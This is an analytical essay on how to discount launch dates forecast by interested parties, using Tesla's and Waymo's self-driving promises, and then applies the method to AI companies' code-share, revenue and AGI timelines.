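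## How to discount a date given by an interested party

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an executive believes the launch date she gives. They don't need to know this to estimate when the cars will arrive, because sincere optimism and salesmanship both make dates too early, and the same method corrects for both. It is to define the milestone, see how long comparable projects took, ask what the speaker would have said if the date were wrong, check the speaker's record, and look for actions that would cost the speaker money if the date slipped.

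Musk's forecast to Tesla's shareholders on 3 December 2026 is a good test case. He said he was 99% confident that the company's driverless software would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

### Define the milestone

Musk didn't say what "work" meant. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reported his caveat that the technology's availability would depend on regulators. That makes the forecast very hard to score. If Tesla's owners are still supervising their cars at the end of 2027, he can say that the software was ready but regulators hadn't approved it.

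A listener can replace the forecast with versions that anyone could check at the end of 2027:

- Tesla owners in at least one US state can legally stop watching the road in their own cars.
- Owners in every US state can.
- Owners in every country can.

Each version includes the one above it, so it can't be more likely than that one. The one-state version is close to what Tesla promised on its October earnings call. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, summarised that promise as unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year. With this version, Tesla would also find it hard to blame regulators for a long delay in Texas, which already allows it to carry passengers with nobody driving.

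### Start from comparable projects

A forecaster who starts from a company's plan inherits the company's optimism. Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which turns Kahneman's outside view into a calculation. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and ranks the overruns. If 80% of past projects overran by 57% or less, adding an "uplift" of 57% to a new estimate should give the project an 80% chance of staying within the increased estimate.

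Britain's Department for Transport published official uplifts in 2004, which Flyvbjerg had worked out with the consultancy COWI.

| Type of project | Added to cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Added for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 15% | 32% |
| Bridge or tunnel | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

An early use of the method was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected a basic cost of £255 million and had set aside another £64 million for surprises, for a total of £319 million. According to the rail uplifts, this was too little for even a 50% chance of staying within budget, which required £357 million. An 80% chance required £400 million.

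Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). It forecast both cost and time better than the usual alternatives, such as computer simulations of the schedule. But planners who know that officials will add 57% can lower their first estimate to compensate. The uplifts also come from finished projects, so they leave out those that were never finished, such as Ford's robotaxi.

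British Treasury guidance also has uplifts for timetables, which add at most 54% for equipment and development projects, a slip ratio of about 1.5. The robotaxi forecasts by Brin, Waymo and Musk slipped by factors of 1.6, 2.8 and 3.7, so a correction designed for ordinary public projects would have been too small for all three.

Nobody publishes official uplifts for self-driving cars, so the size of the discount depends on which projects a forecaster chooses for comparison. Waymo's 2024 plan to open in Austin and Atlanta should be compared with other expansions of a working service, which usually slip by months or not at all. A date for a car that drives itself everywhere on Earth should be compared with attempts to do something no company has done. If two reasonable reference classes give very different answers, keeping both is better than averaging them, because the gap shows how uncertain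 the forecast is.

### What the speaker would have said anyway

Suppose that 10% of the companies at a certain stage of testing will launch a driverless service within two years. One company at that stage needs money and announces that it will launch within two years. Suppose also that 90% of the companies that will launch by then make this announcement, but so do 60% of those that won't, because they are optimistic, short of cash or both.

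An engineer with nothing to gain has also studied the company. She says "within two years" 80% of the time when that is true and 10% when it is false. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 such companies, of which 100 will launch within two years.

| Statement | Made about companies that launch in time | Made about companies that don't | Chance of a launch in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "within two years" | 90 | 540 | 14% |
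| Engineer says "within two years" | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Company won't promise two years | 10 | 360 | 3% |
| Engineer expects longer | 20 | 810 | 2% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely someone is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. For the company it is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and for the engineer it is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives 1.5 to 9, or 14%, for the company and 8 to 9, or 47%, for the engineer. The company probably knows more about its cars than the engineer does, but an outsider learns much less from its announcement.

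The 60% includes sincere optimists as well as liars, so the reader doesn't have to judge the company's honesty but does have to guess that figure. If 80% of the companies that will be late would still promise two years, the promise raises the chance only to 11%. If 30% would, it raises the chance to 25%. Counting how many rivals made the same promise and missed it gives a rough idea of which figure is closer.

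The company's refusal to promise two years is far more informative than its promise. It cuts the chance to 3%, almost as low as after a gloomy answer from the engineer. For the same reason, Musk's most useful remarks on 3 December were probably two that he had little to gain from making. Minutes after he said he was 99% confident, an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Musk replied that Tesla was "a little bit slow" on selling it, Ehsan reported. He also said it would be dangerous to give the public the remote tools that Tesla uses to free stuck cars.

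### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased speaker can still convey.

Suppose a launch is equally likely at any time in the next ten years. The founder knows when it will happen, but she wants investors to expect it one year sooner. If it is five years away, she will say four. Investors who know her bias will add the year back, so she will say three, and they will add two. As each side keeps adjusting to the other, precise dates soon lose their meaning.

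Investors can still believe two vaguer messages, "soon" and "late". "Soon" means any time up to seven years from now, so investors who hear it expect 3.5 years, the middle of that range. "Late" means seven to ten years, so they expect 8.5. If the launch is exactly seven years away, the founder wants investors to expect six. Both 3.5 and 8.5 are 2.5 years from that, so either message suits her equally. If the launch is nearer she prefers "soon", and if it is further away she prefers "late", so she has no reason to send the wrong one.

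The larger the founder's bias, the less investors can learn from what she says. If she wanted them to be only five weeks too hopeful, up to seven different messages could be credible. If she wanted them to be 2.5 years too hopeful, no message could be credible, and they should ignore whatever she said.

This model assumes that investors know exactly how biased the founder is, but the small investors who believed SPAC projections evidently did not. In practice, the first thing to discard is the date's precision. In April 2019 Musk named the second quarter of 2020 for cars that needed no attention from the driver. A sensible listener would have taken this to mean only "fairly soon", and would have remembered that Musk always said so.

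### Musk's record since 2015

Musk has given enough dates for outsiders to measure how late he tends to be. In December 2015, he said Tesla was two years away from a car that could drive itself on any road and in any condition (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin) lists his later forecasts up to April 2019. Hudson Labs (2026), an investor-research firm, scored 151 of his predictions about Tesla from 2019 onwards.

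In the table, a promise of robotaxis counts as kept in January 2026, when Tesla first carried paying passengers in Austin without a safety monitor in the car. Promises about owners' cars count as open because owners still have to supervise the driving.

| Date | Promise | Months promised | Months taken by December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 24 | 132, still open | At least 5.5 |
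| April 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel in about two years | 24 | 116, still open | At least 4.8 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving in 2019 | 13 | 97, still open | At least 7.5 |
| April 2019 | First robotaxis in 2020 | 20 | 81 | 4.1 |
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | 20 | 92, still open | At least 4.6 |
| April 2020 | Robotaxis in some markets in 2021 | 20 | 69 | 3.5 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a human in 2021 | 11 | 71, still open | At least 6.5 |
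| January 2025 | Paid rides without supervision in Austin in June 2025 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | 5 | 17, still open | At least 3.4 |

Tesla has kept three of these promises late, with an average slip ratio of 3.3. That average understates Musk's delays because it leaves out the promises Tesla still hasn't kept, which have taken the longest. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the data and record that each one survived at least until the trial ended.

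You can record an open promise in the same way, which is why "at least" appears in the table. You can often find a median, the middle value, without the exact numbers an average needs. When the nine ratios are in order, the fifth is "at least 4.6", so the median slip ratio is 4.6 or more, however long the open promises take.

Four of the nine promises depend on much the same thing, an owner's car that needs no supervision, so the nine are not independent tests. Tesla could fulfil several of them on the same day. The list also leaves out demonstrations, such as the drive from Los Angeles to New York that Musk promised for 2017, and a different selection would give a different median.

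### One promise, several slip ratios

The result also depends on which milestone counts. At the 2019 Autonomy Day, Musk distinguished between software that had all its features, software that let the driver stop paying attention, and software that regulators would accept (Dennin printed the full quotation). He also promised a million robotaxis.

| Milestone promised in April 2019 | Months promised | Reached | Slip ratio |
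|---|---|---|---|
| Paid robotaxi rides, even with a monitor in the car | 20 | June 2025 | 3.7 |
| Paid rides without a monitor in the car | 20 | January 2026 | 4.1 |
| The whole Austin fleet without monitors | 20 | About August 2026 | 4.4 |
| A million robotaxis | 20 | Not yet | At least 4.6 |
| Owners can stop paying attention | 14 | Not yet | At least 6.6 |

*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) gives the August date. The promise of a million robotaxis may end up with by far the largest slip ratio. On 4 December 2026, Tesla had just under 2,000 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, its main market. If that number doubled every six months, it would pass a million around the middle of 2031, which would make the slip ratio 7.3.

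Journalists sometimes substitute an easier milestone for the one a company promised. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) wrote that letting owners take their attention off the road would "effectively fulfill" Musk's promise of April 2019, even if the law still required someone behind the wheel. That would meet one part of the promise, but not the million robotaxis.

Musk's record varied with the kind of promise he made. Hudson Labs gave a clear verdict on 44 of his predictions from between February 2019 and January 2022, and he met the deadline for eight. Eleven of the 44 were about self-driving or robotaxis, and he met only one of those, for the release of a test version of the software, which he had announced eight days ahead. The other ten were forecasts about what the cars would be able to do, and all of them failed.

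Musk was also late with factories and new models, but by much less than with robotaxis. He expected Tesla's European factory to be working in 2021, and it opened in March 2022, a slip ratio of 1.1. The ratio was 1.5 for the Model S Plaid and 1.9 for the Cybertruck. Anyone who used his record on factories to judge his robotaxi dates would have trusted them far too much.

In January 2020 Musk said Tesla would comfortably deliver more than 500,000 cars that year, and it delivered 499,550. Hudson Labs' strict scoring counts that as a failure, just like his prediction of a million robotaxis. A slip ratio, the percentage by which a company missed its target, distinguishes such cases.

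### Why a fixed multiplier fails

A rule based on a speaker's record, such as multiplying all of Musk's timelines by four, may not fit every forecast. That rule would have worked fairly well on his 2019 forecast of robotaxis. On 12 October 2020, he said the test software would come out on 20 October. The rule would have predicted mid-November, but the software came out on the promised day.

Aurora's dates show the same problem. Its 2021 promise of driverless trucks had a slip ratio of 1.6. In October 2024 the company gave a new date of April 2025, six months away. Multiplying those six months by 1.6 would have put the launch in August, but Aurora's trucks were running without drivers by early May.

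A multiplier that fits a distant launch date is usually too large for a near one. Years before a launch, engineers haven't yet discovered many of the problems they will have to solve. A few months before it, they know most of the remaining jobs, and someone has probably done similar ones before. British transport guidance long allowed for this by adding 44% to road cost estimates at the earliest planning stage, but only 15% and then 3% as the project advanced.

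How much a reader extends a company's timeline should depend on evidence of progress other than the date itself, such as permits, finished vehicles and trips without a monitor. The date alone is a poor guide because companies can keep naming near dates without getting close to the goal. Musk has put full self-driving a year or two away for most of the past decade, and anyone who extended his timeline less each time he named an earlier date would have been wrong again and again.

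### Costly signals

If a company loses little by announcing a date it won't meet, expensive or risky actions may be more informative than announcements, since a company that doesn't expect to launch soon has a reason to avoid them. Suppose the company that needs money starts carrying passengers without safety monitors. If companies that will launch a full service within two years are ten times as likely to do this as the others, the chance that this company will launch one in that time rises from 14% to 63%.

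Four kinds of action are common in this industry, and the order below runs roughly from the most informative to the least.

**Removing the safety monitor** shows that managers accept the risk of a bad crash, which can end the business, as one nearly did for Cruise. It doesn't show that the cars are safe, because a reckless company may remove its monitors too soon. Some companies also remove monitors only in part. Tesla's early cars without monitors had other Tesla cars following them, and by July 2026, a year after the service opened, only 15% of its paid miles had been without a monitor in the car. The share of all trips with no employee in or near the car is therefore more useful than the date of the first such trip.

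**Accepting liability.** Mercedes-Benz took responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while it was driving, which gave the company a strong reason not to release it early. The system initially worked only in slow traffic on certain motorways, so accepting liability was little evidence that it could drive safely elsewhere. Volvo's chief executive promised more broadly in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo had no such car on sale, so it risked no payouts by making the promise. Accepting liability is also weak evidence when a start-up has six months of cash, because the company may be bankrupt before anyone can collect.

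An order is some evidence for a promised date if the buyer has to pay even when the software is late. Waymo's agreement to buy "up to" 62,000 minivans had no announced minimum, and Waymo took less than 1% of them. Even a firm order for ordinary cars puts less money at risk than its price suggests, because the buyer can resell the cars to people who want to drive. The buyer may also be as optimistic as the seller, and then the order shows only that both companies believe the date.

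A launch date is more credible if the company has spent heavily on something that will be useless if the launch slips. Tesla had registered more than 1,200 Cybercabs in Texas by early December 2026. Cybercabs have no steering wheel, so nobody can use them as ordinary cars if the software isn't good enough. That makes them a better signal than Waymo's Jaguars, which still have steering wheels. But GM also spent heavily on a vehicle without a steering wheel, the Origin, and shelved it. Spending shows that managers believe in a product, or at least want others to think so, but they can still be wrong.

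A company may also pass the cost of a missed date to its customers. Tesla said in autumn 2026 that it would start selling Cybercabs to individuals by the end of the year, for about $30,000 plus $300 a month for the software, Ehsan reported. The car works only inside mapped areas, and Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued that private buyers wouldn't be able to use it at all at first. Each sale would move the risk of late software from Tesla to the customer, so rising sales would be weaker evidence of Tesla's confidence than a rise in the number of Cybercabs it keeps.

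Investment raises a similar problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, counted capital investment as useful evidence for forecasters because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That is reasonable when the investors lose money if the technology is late, but an investor who expects to sell her shares before the launch is betting on what the next investor will believe. Sincere bets can also be wrong about the date, as Ford's and GM's were when they lost billions of dollars on self-driving subsidiaries.

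### Applying the method to Musk's forecast for 2027

Musk's first deadline for a fully self-driving car fell in 2017, but Tesla did not let owners stop supervising their cars in any of the ten years from 2017 to 2026. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next attempt by dividing the number of past successes plus one by the number of attempts plus two. By this rule, with no successes in ten years, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

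That is only a starting point, because Tesla now has evidence that it lacked for most of those years. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), its robotaxis work without drivers in eight cities in Texas and Florida and have covered ten million miles. If such a service is four times as likely when the release to owners is less than a year away as when it is further off, the chance of a release in at least one state rises to 27%. If it is eight times as likely, the chance is 42%. Both ratios are guesses, but they suggest that the forecast should be taken seriously if it means a release in at least one state.

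The other versions deserve much less confidence. Tesla hasn't run a driverless service outside two warm states. Nine EU countries have approved its software, but only for drivers who supervise it (Ehsan). The chance of a release in every US state by the end of 2027 is perhaps a few percent, and the chance of one "everywhere on Earth" is almost zero.

Musk's stated confidence hardly changes these estimates, because he would probably sound just as sure about 2027 whether or not Tesla was close. In February 2019 he said he was "certain" that Tesla's self-driving software would have all its features that year, but it did not.

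### Discounting too much

People who distrust a company's dates can go too far and treat an announcement as a sign that the claim is false. In the example of the company that needs money, that would mean lowering the chance below 10% after hearing "within two years". This makes sense only if companies far from a launch are more likely to announce one than companies close to it. That could happen if, for instance, the leading companies stopped giving dates and published their trip numbers instead, but it needs evidence. Waymo missed its 2018 deadline but was running driverless taxis by October 2020, so anyone who had dismissed them as a fantasy was wrong.

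Another mistake is to correct twice for the same bias. Suppose a forecaster hears Musk promise something in two years and multiplies by 3.7, the slip ratio of his 2019 forecast, to get 7.4 years. She then multiplies by 2.2, the factor calculated for investors' tendency to fund the most optimistic firms, and gets more than 16 years. But Musk's record already reflects whatever made him optimistic, including the investors who chose him, so the second multiplication counts their effect again.

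A probability can also be discounted twice. If the starting figure of 10% came from companies that had all announced a two-year launch, it already reflects how unreliable such announcements are. Cutting it to 5% because this company needs money would be a mistake unless it needs money more than the others did.

Critics have interests too. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo described turning a driver-assistance system into a fully self-driving one as a "false summit". Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Tesla follows that strategy and competes with Waymo for passengers and investors. Waymo would have good reason to say this whether or not it was true. Tesla's robotaxis now drive themselves with software that grew out of driver assistance, though owners still have to supervise their own cars.

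Short sellers gain when investors lose faith in a company's dates. They are in some ways more credible than other critics because they lose money if the share price rises. But they are betting on the share price rather than the cars, so those who shorted Tesla after its Autonomy Day could be right about the robotaxis and still lose heavily.

A pessimistic forecast can also serve the forecaster's interests. Perrone, the head of a robotics company, argued in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024) that cars able to drive everywhere could be several decades away, but that vehicles on restricted sites could become commercially viable much sooner. His company is known for automated shuttles and other vehicles on limited routes, which is a reason to check his argument but not to reject it.

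In Perrone's example, a company must drive about four trillion miles to make its cars safe enough if the failure rate falls with the square root of the distance driven. If the rate falls somewhat more slowly, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the company must drive about a billion trillion miles. Such a model is little help in predicting the date, whoever built it, because this change in the exponent multiplies the answer by about 250 million.

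Forecasts by disinterested sceptics also need to be scored carefully. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay that disputes short timelines for advanced AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer lists among his successful forecasts a 2016 statement that Level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. He was right about the carmakers that had promised them, but Waymo had been selling driverless Level 4 rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix since October 2020.

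## What carries over to AI company timelines

Leaders of AI companies also name dates, and they have at least as much to gain from being believed as self-driving executives did. Their most ambitious dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most valuable work at least as well as people can. Lee had been excited by Waymo's minivan order in 2018, and in January 2025 compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry at the time of the order. Nearly two years of results are now available to check that comparison.

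### The money behind the dates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that investors had last valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $852 billion. OpenAI had raised $122 billion that March, and Your AI Reference (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed to go public in May. Both valuations are far higher than that of Cruise, which was worth $30 billion at its peak.

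Anthropic filed publicly for its own listing on 26 October 2026. In an amended filing a week later, it disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

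The $448 billion in commitments comes to about $105 billion a year if spread evenly from October 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so it needs to grow by more than half to cover these commitments, before paying any staff. Rubio-Licht quotes Anthropic's warning that it may take on such obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized". A company in this position has a strong reason to persuade investors and customers that much better models are coming soon.

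Anthropic also has a reason to talk about AI that improves AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft of the prospectus to the regulator on 1 June 2026, and within days it published a report on how much of its own development Claude already did. The timing resembles Tesla's Autonomy Day, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic used the same report to call for the option of a verifiable global pause in AI development, which is hard to explain as an effort to sell shares.

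The competition for researchers is fiercer than it was for self-driving engineers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. In 2016, Sebastian Thrun put the going rate for self-driving talent at $10 million a person. A near date for AGI matters less to a recruit who gets shares she can sell at once, as Meta's staff can, than a near date for self-driving cars did to an engineer joining a start-up with no product on the market. It probably has more effect on who applies, because someone who expects AGI within five years has a stronger reason to work at a company trying to build it.

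### Revenue, tests and tolerable errors

Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Aurora lost $135 for every dollar in the second. Investors in Anthropic can therefore judge an existing business, whereas Aurora's investors in 2021 had only projections. Anthropic's investors are still paying for growth, since a $1 trillion valuation is about 15 times its current yearly revenue. Blodget (2026) estimated from quarterly figures in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely rose between July and September. But Anthropic could miss its boldest dates by years and still have customers.

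Outsiders can also test a new AI model on the day a company releases it, which nobody outside Waymo could do with its cars in 2018. Sarma and colleagues describe two weaknesses in these tests. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, which is like choosing the route for a demonstration drive. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and had access to most of its problems and answers, but the test's contributors learned this only when OpenAI announced a result. Companies also keep some models private, so outsiders can't check claims about them.

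The third difference is that mistakes by AI software often do little harm. Suppose a program takes an engineer an hour to write. An AI writes it in seconds and gets it right 80% of the time, and she needs five minutes to check it. She now spends an average of 17 minutes on it, five to check and 12 because she has to write it herself a fifth of the time. A taxi that finished only 80% of its trips safely would be useless. AI companies can therefore sell a product years before it is reliable and use the income to improve it.

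These differences explain why Lee's comparison has proved a poor guide to business. Nearly two years after Fiat Chrysler announced the minivan order, Waymo still hadn't opened driverless rides to the public. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). But Lee asked whether the timelines were too aggressive, and the broadest ones are not yet due. The week Lee wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

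### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made a narrower forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He said people would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

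He didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment in general, so most listeners would have understood him to mean the whole profession's code. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as "all the code produced". He also didn't say whether he was counting lines, finished changes or working hours, and the share can be very different for each.

By its later deadline, September 2025, the forecast was wrong on the broad reading. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are far below 90%. In October, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that even Anthropic had probably not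 reached 90%.

Amodei then defended a narrower claim. He said that some people thought his prediction had been wrong, but that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true now", according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*. This is doubtful, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, at least six months after he spoke. He may have meant particular teams or measured the share differently.

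Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), and the figure appears in Anthropic's prospectus. It deserves more trust than Amodei's remarks because it describes the present and because Anthropic could have to pay investors if it is false. The legal safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

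Read most generously, Amodei's forecast came true a year late at Anthropic, which makes the tool. If Anthropic crossed 90% between June and September 2026, the slip ratio is between 2.5 and 3, about the same as Waymo's for its 2018 launch. Read broadly, the forecast has probably still not come true. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google's production code, and few companies are better placed than Google to use AI.

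The second half of the forecast also failed. Two months after the March 2026 deadline, AI's share of Anthropic's own code was still only somewhere above 80%. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), but he is far from a typical programmer. Amodei had said "may", though, so his error is smaller than if he had said "will".

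Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have been a poor guide to productivity. An engineer who writes 100 useful lines a day could keep writing them herself and have an AI add 900 lines of throwaway scripts. AI would then write 90% of her code without making her much more productive. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, while Amodei thought it would make them ten times as productive.

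Anthropic's later numbers show how loosely code output is connected to the pace of model improvement. The Decoder reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. 金融界 put the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Either output rose more than fivefold in a few months or Anthropic changed how it counts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

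### Forecasts that came true early

AI companies have also made forecasts for specific dates that proved too cautious, which was rare in self-driving. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic aimed to end 2026 with revenue at an annual rate of $20 billion, or $26 billion in its best case. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion. By contrast, Aurora's 2025 revenue was about a fortieth of what it had projected.

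At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's AI Safety Level 3 that year. He described this as the point at which a model could help an unskilled person do dangerous biological work that now takes a doctorate in virology. Anthropic activated the matching safeguards in May 2025. This forecast succeeded less clearly than the one about revenue, because Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached the level, and in May it said only that it could not rule out that the model had.

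| Claim | Months promised | Months taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code, counting only Anthropic | 6 | 15 to 18 | 2.5 to 3 |
| AI writes 90% of code everywhere | 6 | 21, probably still open | Probably at least 3.5 |
| Anthropic's revenue reaches $26 billion a year | 14 | 8 at most | 0.6 at most |
| A Claude model needs Level 3 safeguards | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Forecasters with nothing to sell have sometimes expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and 52% by 2025. It scored 50% by June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected. Moving every predicted AI date later would therefore sometimes make the error worse.

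A handful of claims is too few to show how late AI companies usually are, and the two early ones come from a company whose sales grew exceptionally fast. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is small in a ten-year forecast, but a six-month forecast that runs one or two years late has a slip ratio of 3 to 5.

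### Where a rare failure is costly

The comparison with driving holds best for work in which one mistake in a thousand is too many, such as prescribing drugs or controlling a power grid without supervision. A simple model shows how long the last part of such work can take. Suppose an AI agent completes half of all tasks that take a person an hour, and is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate like this fitted some test results fairly well.

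Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The last column applies that pace.

| Success rate required | Longest task the agent can do now | Time until it can do hour-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | Already can |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 5.5 years |

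An agent that looks nearly finished in a demonstration may be more than five years from doing the same job alone. Even if the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every three months, reaching 99.9% reliability would still take more than two years. Self-driving cars had the same difficulty with rare street scenes.

An engineer who reviews AI-written code does a job like that of a safety monitor in a robotaxi. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt, so at most about 12% were the equivalent of driverless. When someone says AI "does" a certain share of a job, it matters how often the AI works with nobody watching, just as it does for a taxi.

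Liability also limits the comparison with self-driving cars. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mercedes-Benz accepted liability for its cars in slow traffic, but a company can't fully accept liability for harm on the scale Anthropic describes, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

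### Founders, forecasters and evaluators

Shane Legg is the best example for separating belief from salesmanship, because he published his dates before he had a company. In a blog post in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as his average. In 2011 he said he was leaving the forecast unchanged, and the distribution he described implies even odds by about 2027. In November 2026 Digg reported that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%.

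Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and made its founders rich, yet Legg's date hardly moved. He made his forecast before he had a stake in the company, so the stake can't have caused it. The forecast may have led him to start the company, since a person who expected AGI in 2100 would have been much less likely to do so. The public hears from Legg partly because he was an early optimist, and his consistency doesn't make him right. "Minimal AGI" may also be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2009.

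Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier. In March 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three, which moved the early end of his range from 2030 to 2028. Musk's date for full self-driving, by contrast, slipped by about a year every year. A predicted date that stays the same or moves earlier is some evidence of real progress, though a speaker can also move it earlier because rivals have done so.

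| Source | Possible reason to favour an early date | Estimate for AGI or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | No company yet | Most likely 2025, average 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | Better than even before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2028 or 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2025 | Known for warning about AI, but left OpenAI in 2024 | About 2027, later moved to about 2030 |
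| Prediction markets, early 2026 | Little | The 2030s |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Mixed | 2047 |

Sarma and colleagues are the source for everything here except Legg's two statements and Hassabis's one. The definitions of AGI differ, and the survey was about machines that beat people at every task, a stricter definition than Legg's. Still, the people with the most to gain expect AGI soonest, just as the self-driving companies expected robotaxis soonest.

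Kokotajlo's case suggests that money doesn't explain the whole gap. When he left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. A year later, his forecast date was as early as any executive's. However, he learned the field inside a leading company, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and people at AI companies share social circles, which can lead them into the same errors.

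The academic survey is a poor anchor too. Its median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in the survey a year before. When researchers asked about the automation of all jobs instead of all tasks, the median was 2116. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions about AI and could not tell the experts' from the amateurs'.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence than a predicted date because it is based partly on the company's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. METR doesn't sell models, but it depends on companies for access, and its work would get less attention if AI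 were progressing slowly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

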